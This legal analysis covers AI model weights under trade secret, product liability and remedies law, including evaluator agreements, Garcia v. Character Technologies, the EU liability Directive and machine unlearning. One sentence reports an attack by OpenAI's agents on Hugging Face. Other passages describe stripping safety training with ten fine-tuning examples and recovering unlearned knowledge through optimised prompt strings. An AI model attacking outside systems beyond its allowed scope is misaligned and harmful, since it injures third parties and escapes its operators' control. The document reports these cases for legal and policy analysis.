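An engineer who believes that a laboratory has illegally concealed a dangerous incident can send internal test results to California's attorney general in confidence and be immune from trade secret liability. The immunity does not apply if the engineer sends them to a newspaper, an independent research group or the UK's AI Security Institute. It also does not apply if the laboratory's conduct is dangerous but legal, which is a serious gap while few laws govern what developers must do. The immunity does not excuse breaking into files, and it does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract.

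Copying the weights themselves would be especially hard to justify, since test results or internal messages would usually be enough to report a violation. Even a whistleblower with a good case may have to defend a lawsuit before a court recognizes the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company's employee took documents and gave them to a lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset because the employee had not yet established the facts the immunity depends on.

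Courts can examine secrets without making them public. A judge can issue a protective order limiting who sees the evidence and what they may do with it. Before ordering disclosure of an alleged trade secret, the judge must let its owner explain under seal why it should stay confidential. In software cases, experts often read source code on a computer with no internet connection and may print only a few pages. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement for authors who wanted to inspect its training data. A limit on printing would be pointless for weights. The experts would need enough computing power to run the model, and the order would mainly have to stop anyone from taking a copy of the file out of the room.

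### The evaluator agreements of 2026

Protective orders require a lawsuit, and whistleblowers usually act after something has gone wrong. In late 2026 two developers used contracts to give outsiders access without waiting for either. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

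| Route | Who may receive the secret | Limits on making it public |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower immunity | Officials and lawyers | Disclosure must be confidential, or under seal in court |
| Protective order | People the court approves | The court decides |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six METR employees | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| OpenAI's agreements | Staff of four organisations, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

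These agreements suggest that secrecy and outside scrutiny are compatible. A developer that gives evaluators access under a duty of confidence is still taking reasonable measures to protect secrecy, so it keeps its trade secrets. The redaction terms are also defensible in principle, because without them a report could reveal a training method or explain how to get past a security system.

The developer has an interest in how much counts as confidential. An embarrassing test result may also be commercially valuable to competitors, so a broad reading of "confidential information" could remove it from a report. Anthropic's power to redact is narrower as written, but its other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights than METR. A neutral person who could review disputed redactions, as a judge does under a protective order, would reduce the problem.

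The bank comparison is also limited because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, so a bank cannot send them away. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to have them. If they suspected a crime, the whistleblower immunity would protect them from trade secret liability for reporting it to officials in confidence, even if a redaction clause let Anthropic remove it from their public report. If they found something dangerous but lawful, their ability to disclose it would depend on the agreement.

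## Whether weights are a product for liability purposes

When a defective product injures someone, its maker usually owes compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution. This rule, called strict liability, applies to products in most American states and throughout the EU, but generally not to services or information. If weights are not a product, someone harmed by a model must usually prove negligence, which requires evidence of what the developer knew and what a careful company would have done.

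### Tangible property and its analogies

American product liability is mostly state law. Judges often draw on the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body. The Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also counts other items, such as electricity, when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property.

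A downloaded file is not tangible property in the ordinary sense, so a plaintiff injured by a model would have to argue by analogy. Electricity is a helpful comparison because a supplier delivers it in a standard form to many customers who cannot inspect it. Everyone who downloads published weights likewise receives an identical file, and the developer is far better placed to test it. The Restatement's commentary also suggests looking to sales law, which treats mass-marketed software as goods and software written for one customer as a service. Published weights resemble mass-marketed software. Hosted access looks more like a service because the customer receives the model's answers but not the file.

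Courts are much less willing to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product even though its paper and binding are. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, the technical tools to which Krause later compared the gun files, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be treated like the charts.

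Under *Winter*, a court could classify a model's weights and its answers differently. The weights are closer to the aeronautical chart. But if a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, its answer looks just like a sentence from the mushroom encyclopedia. An injured user would therefore want to frame the case as being about a faulty tool, and the developer would want to frame it as being about a false statement.

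### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 at 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots that imitated *Game of Thrones* characters on an app called Character A.I. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case to proceed, including the product liability claims.

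Florida follows an older Restatement section that does not define "product", so the court looked at decisions about other apps, which conflicted. One California judge had called Facebook a service, while another had found some functions of social media platforms close enough to tangible property to count as products. A Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product after a plaintiff alleged that it distracted a driver and caused a crash.

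The court treated Character A.I. as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, did not let them exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. Her complaints about what the characters said concerned expression. But the court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects.

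Age checks, reporting tools and content settings are part of the software around a model, but human mannerisms, such as stuttering or typing "Uhm", probably come at least partly from training, and therefore from the weights. A later plaintiff could cite this part of the ruling to argue that a trained behaviour can be a design defect. But training also produces a model's tendency to give dangerous advice. If every trained tendency counts as design, the exclusion for ideas and expression would cover almost nothing.

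The ruling has limited authority because the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts need not follow it. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury or appeals court considered the case. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents the ruling as extending the design-focused approach of the social media cases to AI. Goldman was more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warning that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope".

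### Google as the maker of a component

Garcia also sued Google as the maker of a component. Character A.I.'s founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable for a component that was not defective if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made the product defective.

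The court found that Garcia had alleged enough, at that stage, to claim that Google supplied a component of the app. Her complaint alleged that the app's underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips Google provided. In the court's view, it would not have been enough to allege only that the app used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. The defect Garcia identified was the human-like character of the model itself.

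This distinction matters to developers of open-weight models. Publishing a paper that describes its methods probably does not make a developer a component supplier to a company that builds something similar. But if another company's app contains the developer's weights file, the developer has supplied part of that app, and a plaintiff would not need to rely on similarity alone.

The order on Google's liability appears to be the closest an American court has come to ruling on weights. The court accepted that a model could be a defective component but did not decide whether a model is a product apart from the application around it, and no other court appears to have decided this either. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes that existing doctrines are flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. That is plausible for an app that a company designs and sells,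 but much less certain for weights that other people download and alter.

### How the states have pleaded their cases

Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit against an AI chatbot company when it sued Character Technologies in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June and pleaded strict liability, alleging that "ChatGPT is a product subject to Florida's strict product liability laws". The complaint uses both of the usual tests for a design defect, alleging that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and that its dangers outweigh its benefits, given that OpenAI could have adopted a safer design.

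The same complaint refers to "the services of their ChatGPT product" and, in a claim about children's data, describes OpenAI as operating an online service. Plaintiffs are allowed to plead inconsistent theories, but OpenAI will presumably quote these passages if it argues that ChatGPT is a service.

The later state suits rely mainly on other laws. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging breaches of consumer protection law (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Texas sued on 23 October under its deceptive trade practices law (Smalley, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, 2026).

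Under consumer protection law, a state can sue without establishing whether ChatGPT is a product. Florida's statute, for example, covers "any good or service, or any property, whether tangible or intangible". But the state must prove that OpenAI acted deceptively or unfairly, whereas in a strict liability case a defect is enough.

California's suit of 16 November concerns the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls OpenAI's models "complex software" but relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Product liability would have been a poor fit because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing, so it had not distributed the relevant weights to anyone. A public nuisance claim concerns a danger to the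 community and does not require a product or a customer.

Private plaintiffs have more reason to plead strict liability, because they want compensation for their own injuries. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who allege that "ChatGPT (GPT-4o)", which names both the service and the model behind it, was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. According to Bernard and Hendrix, many similar cases are now coordinated in one proceeding in California's state courts. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gives an unofficial count of about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI. None of these suits appears to treat the weights as a separate product.

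Congress could settle the matter. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. The bill's definition of an AI system includes data systems as well as software, which would help a plaintiff whose case concerned weights. A company that substantially modified and deployed someone else's system could be liable as a developer. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and neither chamber appears to have passed it.

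### The EU's new Directive

The EU has already decided that software is a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that left the point uncertain. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old directive continues to govern products placed there before that date. (The articles do not clearly cover a product placed on the market on 9 December itself, although a recital suggests that the new rules apply.)

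A directive takes effect through national legislation, which member states must have in force by 9 December. Their rules may not be stricter or looser than the Directive's except where it permits this. If a country is late, an injured person cannot sue a company there directly under the Directive. Judges must interpret the country's existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can without rewriting that law.

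It is unclear how the new rules' starting date applies to published weights. Suppose a developer uploads a model in November 2026, before the new rules apply, and someone downloads it in 2028. Under the European Commission's guidance on product rules, each unit of a physical product is placed on the market separately, so a toaster made and sold in 2028 falls under the new rules even if its design is old. If each download is a separate unit, the new rules cover the 2028 copy. If the file is a single product placed on the market at upload, the old rules may govern every copy, and the normal ten-year limit on claims would run from that date. It is easier to tell when a hosted model was placed on the market, because the Directive treats a substantial modification as a new release.

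### Are bare weights software, information or a component?

Article 4 of the Directive defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes software, electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files, such as a design for a 3D printer. Recital 13 gives AI systems as an example of software. Software counts whether the customer installs it or uses it over a network, so hosted access does not raise the American problem of distinguishing products from services. But the same recital excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software".

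The exclusion for information follows a 2021 decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union that resembles *Winter*. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

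A developer can reasonably argue that bare weights are information too, because they do nothing until separate inference code loads them. The recitals exclude digital files "as such", and the legislators expressly excepted digital manufacturing files, which suggests that other functional data files are not products. The legislators also listed AI systems but not models, although the EU's AI Act distinguishes the two.

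An injured person can reply that software is a product because it can cause damage when it runs, and that weights largely determine what a running AI system does. If weights were not software, a company could split a dangerous chatbot into harmless inference code and a weights file, and argue that neither was a defective product. The comparison with source code also helps the injured person. Programmers normally turn source code into a program before anyone uses it, and that program is a product. Weights have no such later form, because the computer loads the published file itself. Weights that a company publishes for people to run are therefore better read as software, though no court has tested this reading.

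Often the injured person will not need to prove that weights are themselves a product, because weights inside an application easily meet the Directive's definition of a component. The Directive defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that is integrated into or connected to a product. A navigation system's supply of traffic data can be a component, so a component may consist largely of information. The maker of a defective component is liable if the application's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration, and if the component made the application defective.

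Whether bare weights are a product matters most when there is no such application, for example when a user downloads the weights and runs them at home. If the product's manufacturer did not control the integration, the recitals allow a claim against the component's maker only where "the component itself is a product".

### Free and open-source models

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt if the licence lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute the model. If a company builds that model into an app, the company is liable for defects in the model and the university is not.

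Many open-weight models would not qualify for the Directive's open-source exemption because their licences are too restrictive. A company may also be acting commercially when it gives weights away, since the Directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a business. If it publishes a model to attract customers to its paid hosting service, the free download looks like part of that business. The recitals also treat software as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it and the supplier uses that data for more than security or compatibility. Someone who downloads weights from an open website may pay nothing and provide no data, so courts will have to decide how closely the download must be linked to a paid service to count as commercial.

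### When a model is defective

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including foreseeable misuse by groups such as children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" would not be a complete defence. A developer also cannot escape liability by pointing out that nobody programmed a particular answer. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes.

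The Directive sets no acceptable error rate. If a model answers ten million health questions a year and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, it gives 100 dangerous answers a year. A court could find the model defective because the public expects better, or decide that it is not defective because no medical product is perfect. A later model that makes fewer mistakes does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

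In one respect, defects are easier to prove in weights than in physical goods. A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. That inference is stronger for exact copies of a weights file than for car brakes from a single production run, which can differ slightly. The claimant would still have to show that the model ran under comparable conditions, because rounding, hidden instructions and random word choice can change its answers.

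Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves. A person who loses money by following a chatbot's investment advice therefore has no claim, and neither does a company whose network a model has broken into, though both may be able to sue under other laws.

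### Control and modification after release

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was within its control. A provider of hosted access keeps that control because it can replace the weights at any time.

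It is less clear who controls published weights. A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates. A developer can post a corrected model, so it arguably keeps legal control of a file that it cannot recall. Under the recitals, a manufacturer has no duty to issue updates and is not liable for an owner's failure to install one. A developer that learns of a new danger and does nothing is therefore more exposed than one that publishes a fix. A fix does not excuse a defect already in the original file, although a user who carelessly ignored the fix might receive less compensation.

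Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. If product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee;
- it creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

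Training a general chatbot to diagnose skin cancer would probably meet both conditions, but rounding its weights so that it fits on a laptop usually would not. Ordinary fine-tuning is harder to classify, since even harmless training data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

The condition about foresight could leave a developer that assesses risks thoroughly with more responsibility than one that does so carelessly. A careful developer that publishes weights will predict many of the ways people might fine-tune them, and the more changes it predicts, the fewer count as substantial. A court could avoid this by requiring the developer to have foreseen the particular change, not just fine-tuning in general.

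Open-weight licences create a second problem, because a manufacturer also has control over a modification if it "authorises or consents to" it, and these licences usually permit modification. Read literally, the definition makes the publisher answerable for fine-tuning by strangers. The recitals provide that a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it, but a licence grants permission. A court would probably be reluctant to hold a publisher responsible for thousands of models the publisher has never heard of. It could interpret consent as approval of a specific modification, though the definition contains no such limit.

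Someone who modifies a product has a defence if the defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect. A garage that replaces a car's brakes can use this defence when the steering fails. Full fine-tuning changes numbers throughout the weights file, so there may be no unaffected part. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a small set of new ones, but the new weights can still influence every answer.

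### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under the Directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The judge must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The judge can also require the defendant to compile documents and present them in an understandable form. In a case about a model, a claimant should ask for safety tests, training records, conversation logs and a chance to run the exact version involved.

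The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose this evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A developer that failed to build in legally required logging could therefore face a presumption of defect.

A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example and say that the claimant does not have to explain how the model works. This helps claimants because nobody can find a defect by reading the weights. American plaintiffs can also demand documents and test results, but they generally have no equivalent presumption and rely heavily on expert witnesses.

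The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. Developers know that models sometimes give false medical advice, but they may not know that a model will fail on a particular pair of medicines. The Directive does not settle how narrowly to define the defect when applying this defence.

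### A worked example

Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a general chat model in 2027. Its licence lets anyone modify the weights, and the company makes money by hosting the model. A second company fine-tunes the weights on medical conversations and licenses the result to a third, which builds a health app and sells it in Florida and Germany. A user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The app wrongly answers yes, and the user's kidneys fail.

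Experts then ask the same question 1,000 times at each stage. The original weights produce the dangerous answer once and the fine-tuned weights 20 times. The finished app produces it 80 times, because the app company instructed the model to sound confident and never refer users to a pharmacist. Of the app's 80 dangerous answers, the original model accounts for about 1, fine-tuning for 19 and the app's instructions for 60. This division is approximate, since the same instructions might have added fewer dangerous answers with the original model.

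| Defendant | Claim in Florida | Claim in Germany | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| App company | Defective design of the app, or negligence | Manufacturer of a defective product | The harm came from information |
| Fine-tuning company | Maker of a defective component, or negligence | Manufacturer of a defective component | The app's instructions caused the defect |
| Publisher | Maker of a defective component, or negligence | Manufacturer of a defective component, or of software | The defect arose after release |

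In Florida, the user would follow *Garcia* and criticise the app's design, including the instructions and the lack of a check against a database of drug interactions. The app company would cite *Winter*, because the user, like the mushroom pickers, was injured by believing a false statement. If the court agreed, the strict liability claim would fail, but the negligence claim could continue. That claim would be fairly strong because the company wrote the instruction not to mention pharmacists.

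The fine-tuning company resembles an ordinary parts supplier, since it licensed its weights to a business that would build them into something else. The user would still need to persuade the court that weights are similar enough to tangible property. The fine-tuning company could also argue that its component was reasonably safe until the app company gave it bad instructions, although 20 dangerous answers in 1,000 make that hard to show.

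The publisher is the hardest party to sue. Under the Restatement section that Florida follows, a product must reach the user without substantial change, and fine-tuning changed this model considerably. One dangerous answer in 1,000 may also be too few to make a general chat model defective. Offering the download for free is a weaker defence, because American courts have applied strict liability to free samples that businesses use to attract customers.

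In Germany, the claim is easiest to make against the app company. Its app is software, the Directive covers kidney failure as a type of damage, and the company is responsible for the components it chose. The company could cite the horseradish decision and argue that the answer was mere information. But that case concerned a fixed text printed in a newspaper, whereas the app produced its answer by running, and the Directive expressly refers to damage from running software.

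The user could also sue the fine-tuning company without establishing that weights are software. That company is not liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the app's design. If the weights themselves were defective, both companies are liable and the user can recover the full amount from either. A contract between the companies may determine who bears the cost in the end, but it cannot reduce what they owe the user.

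The publisher would argue that the defect did not exist when it released the weights, and that it did not control the fine-tuning. The user would answer that the publisher's licence permitted the fine-tuning. The case could then depend on whether that permission counts as consent. A disclaimer in the licence would not protect the publisher from the user's claim. Because the publisher is American, the Directive also allows a claim against whoever imported the weights into the EU. When the weights are downloaded, the importer may be the app company, which the user can sue anyway.

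The outcome could change if the user had downloaded the fine-tuned weights and run them at home with a free program. There would be no app company to sue, and the claim against the fine-tuning company would depend on whether bare weights count as software under German law or are sufficiently like tangible property under Florida law. In both places, this user would have a weaker claim than the app's customer, even though the weights caused more of the harm.

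## Recall, seizure and deletion of weights

Damages compensate people harmed by a model but leave the weights in use. To end that use, a court or regulator can order someone to recall, hand over or delete the weights. Legislators designed most of these remedies for physical objects, and the remedies work on weights only while somebody knows where the copies are.

### What each remedy assumes

A recall depends on the maker being able to find the units. A carmaker can trace cars through serial numbers and lists of registered owners, and every repair leaves one fewer dangerous car on the road. Downloaded copies of a weights file have no serial numbers, and anyone who holds a copy can make more while the recall is under way.

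Seizure works only if taking an object deprives its holder of it. Marshals can stop a counterfeiter by taking the printing plates, but if they take a drive containing weights, anyone with a backup loses only the drive. An order to return stolen property likewise depends on there being one thing to give back, such as a painting, but a thief who returns a weights file may still have a copy.

Deletion suits weights better than recall or seizure because it targets the information rather than a physical object. But it assumes that every copy can be found. The person carrying out the order has to track down all backups and any copies on colleagues' machines, and the court usually has to rely on that person's word that none remain.

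### Court orders in copyright and trade secret cases

Section 503 of the US Copyright Act (U.S. Code, *Remedies for infringement*, 2024) lets a court impound allegedly infringing copies while a lawsuit is pending. If the plaintiff wins, the court may order "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of the copies. Both powers also cover printing plates, moulds, master tapes and other articles that can be used to reproduce such copies.

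A novelist could therefore challenge a model's weights on two grounds. If the weights retain the novel, they may themselves be an infringing copy. Alternatively, the novelist could compare the weights to a printing plate, because running the model produces infringing text. The second argument avoids the dispute over whether weights are a copy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a plate prints only one book, while a model that can recite a chapter can also draft leases and repair code.

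Section 503 leaves the choice of remedy to the court. The House committee's report on the section says a judge may have the articles sold or given to the plaintiff to "avoid needless waste". Giving the novelist a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would be absurd, so an injunction ordering the developer to block the infringing outputs will often be more sensible. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum points out that the remedy in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about pirated books, covered the stored datasets but not the model's weights. No American court appears to have ordered the destruction of a large language model under section 503.

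The Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows injunctions and, in extraordinary circumstances, seizure without warning the other side. The applicant must show, among other things, that the target would probably hide or destroy the material if warned. The court must hold a hearing within seven days and, until then, keep any seized storage device off networks unless both parties agree to connect it. These rules suit weights fairly well, but only between the theft and the first upload.

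An American injunction normally binds the defendant, its staff and agents, and anyone acting in concert with them who knows about the order. It does not bind a stranger who independently downloads the same model weights.

### The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than the courts. Since 2019 it has required companies to delete models built on data they obtained or used unlawfully.

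| Company and year | Data | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook data collected through an app | The data and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Users' photos and videos | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts, and models built on users' uploads |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's personal information | The data and any models built on it |
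| Ring, 2023 | Home-camera videos | Unlawfully used data and models built on it |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Schoolchildren's data | Unlawfully collected data and models built on it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face images used to identify suspected shoplifters | The images and algorithms developed from them |

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, gave the company ten days to delete everything that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. The company also had to swear that it had done so and name everyone it had shared the data with. The FTC went further with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, by also requiring it to direct third parties to delete their images and derived algorithms.

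These orders have had some effect. The law firm Mintz (2024) describes a January 2022 report in which Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed that it had deleted the models. In other cases there may have been no model to delete. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that nobody had alleged that Kurbo, a weight-loss app, trained a model on the children's data.

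Deletion can come years after a company receives the data. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai. The FTC's settlement with OkCupid in March 2026 concerned how the site describes its data practices, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had deleted any models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that nobody knows whether derived models survive elsewhere.

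The legal basis for the FTC's model deletion orders is thin. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) found no statute or regulation specific to model deletion and no court ruling on it. The FTC relied on its general powers, mostly in settlements. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that one of those powers does not let the FTC recover a company's past profits. Wilf-Townsend argues that the FTC can still order deletion because deletion is neither a monetary remedy nor a remedy for past conduct.

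Wilf-Townsend's main criticism is that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any unlawful data in the training set requires deletion of the whole model. That was tolerable for a face recognition model built largely on the disputed photos. But the same rule would require a developer to destroy a model trained on 20 trillion tokens if the data unlawfully included a single 100,000-token novel, which is one 200-millionth of the total. Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the developer was, who would suffer from deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would work. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2025, replies that courts would then have to value the data's contribution, a difficulty that deletion had usefully avoided.

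Kaminski also reviews an article by Christina Lee, who distinguishes deleting a model because its training data was tainted from deleting it because it is harmful in use. Lee regards the second kind of deletion as a product recall, with Rite Aid as the main example. The distinction matters for safety because a model can be dangerous whether or not its training data was lawful. Most of the FTC's orders concern tainted data, so they are poor precedents for withdrawing a model because of what it can do.

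### The EU's power to recall a model

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act expressly allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk binding. It can fine a provider that ignores a request.

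The Act does not explain what it means to recall a model. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines recall and withdrawal for AI *systems*, with recall meaning "any measure aiming to achieve" the system's return, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. If the same definition applies to models, a provider that asks every known user to delete the weights has arguably carried out a recall, even if nobody complies. The definition also concerns systems supplied to "deployers", which excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it would not cover a hobbyist's copy.

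Withdrawal means preventing further supply. A provider can achieve that for its own download page, but not for pages that other people control.

### Why unlearning differs from deleting a file

Courts could avoid ordering the destruction of a whole model if developers could remove only the offending part. A novel is easy to find and delete in a training dataset, but it has no known location in the weights. Training on the novel changes numbers throughout the network, and the model uses the same numbers for other tasks. Retraining from scratch without the novel removes its influence but costs about as much as the original training.

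Machine unlearning is a cheaper alternative that adjusts the finished weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines success as behaving like a model retrained without the unwanted material. Some recent methods come close on standard tests. *BLADE* (2026) tests one on questions about fictitious authors, whom a model cannot have learned about elsewhere. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 is the most leakage, the method scored 0.01 on the smallest set of facts to forget. Gradient ascent, a simpler method that trains a model away from the unwanted answers, scored 1.335.

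The method held up less well when the researchers trained the model again on the removed facts, as did the next-best method. That is a harsh test, since any model can learn facts it is trained on. The finding in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* is more worrying for courts, because models tended to recover the forgotten content even when the further training used harmless data that excluded it. A model that had never seen the content should not do this, so the unlearned weights must have retained something.

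*SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. In one experiment it describes, attackers added optimised strings to their prompts and recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge without access to the weights. How often material returns after further training depends on the method, the new data and the amount of training, so there is no general figure.

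Unlearning may satisfy an order to stop producing a work, especially if the provider hosts the model, adds a filter and controls who can fine-tune it. Unlearning is a riskier response to orders like those GEMA won in Munich against OpenAI and Suno, because the court treated songs memorised in the weights as infringing copies themselves.

Removing a capability is even harder than removing the text of a novel, because a developer can list the novel's passages. The ability to break into a network draws on an enormous amount of ordinary writing about programming, much of which also helps a model repair security flaws.

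### Hosted, licensed and published weights

What a court can achieve depends mostly on who has copies.

| | Hosted only | Licensed to known customers | Published and mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the weights | The provider | The provider and listed customers | Anyone |
| What an order can achieve | Shutdown, replacement or filtering within hours | An end to use, deletion and sworn confirmation | Removal from major sites, and an end to open use by known companies |
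| What may survive | The provider's file, and models distilled from its answers | Hidden copies and fine-tuned versions | Almost every private copy |

A provider can switch off a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and can switch it back on if the shutdown order turns out to be mistaken. But a shutdown does not delete the weights, so a court that fears theft or secret internal use also needs to control the file containing them.

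If weights are licensed, a court can start from a customer list. The developer can require each customer to delete the file, and a good licence will extend that duty to fine-tuned versions and allow an audit. Hardware could make recall more reliable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) discusses trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a chip that can keep weights secret while running them. If the weights ran only there, and only with a key that expired each month, the developer could recall them by refusing to renew the key.

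Publishing a model's weights removes most of these options. Suppose 100,000 people download a model. Even if a court got 99.9% of them to delete it, 100 copies would remain, and any one of them could be used to distribute the model again. According to Gomes, the Hugging Face platform hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many derived from others, and free tools let people run such models on home computers.

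A court can still order the developer and the main platforms to take the file down, but its power over later distributors depends on the legal claim. If the weights contain a copy of a copyrighted work, the copyright owner can sue each new distributor, because copyright binds even people who have no agreement with the owner. According to the notes to the U.S. Code, an injunction issued in one state can be enforced against the same defendant anywhere in the country, but each new distributor requires a new case, and a foreign distributor may be out of reach. A trade secret owner has a weaker position once the file is widely available, as happened in the DVD industry. The FTC's orders bind the company and those acting with it. The strongest claim against a stranger who reposts a dangerous model may therefore belong to someone with no interest in the danger, such as a songwriter whose lyrics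 the model memorised.

Taking down the main copies of a model is still worthwhile against some harms. If teenagers are using an image model to make fake nude pictures of classmates, some will stop if the model is harder to find. But a takedown will do little to stop a criminal group that needs only one copy of a model that can attack networks.

### Duties before release

When a single surviving copy of the weights is enough to cause harm, no order issued after publication can undo the release. Damages and penalties may discourage the next developer, but only duties that apply before the upload can prevent the harm. Such duties might require a developer to test the model, offer it through hosted access for a trial period, or keep the weights private if the tests go badly.

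The tests would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, compromised a model's safety training. The researchers did this to closed models as well as open ones, and Gomes concludes that restricting open weights doesn't address the real weakness. But the provider of a closed model can withdraw fine-tuning access after discovering the problem, which the publisher of an open one can't do.

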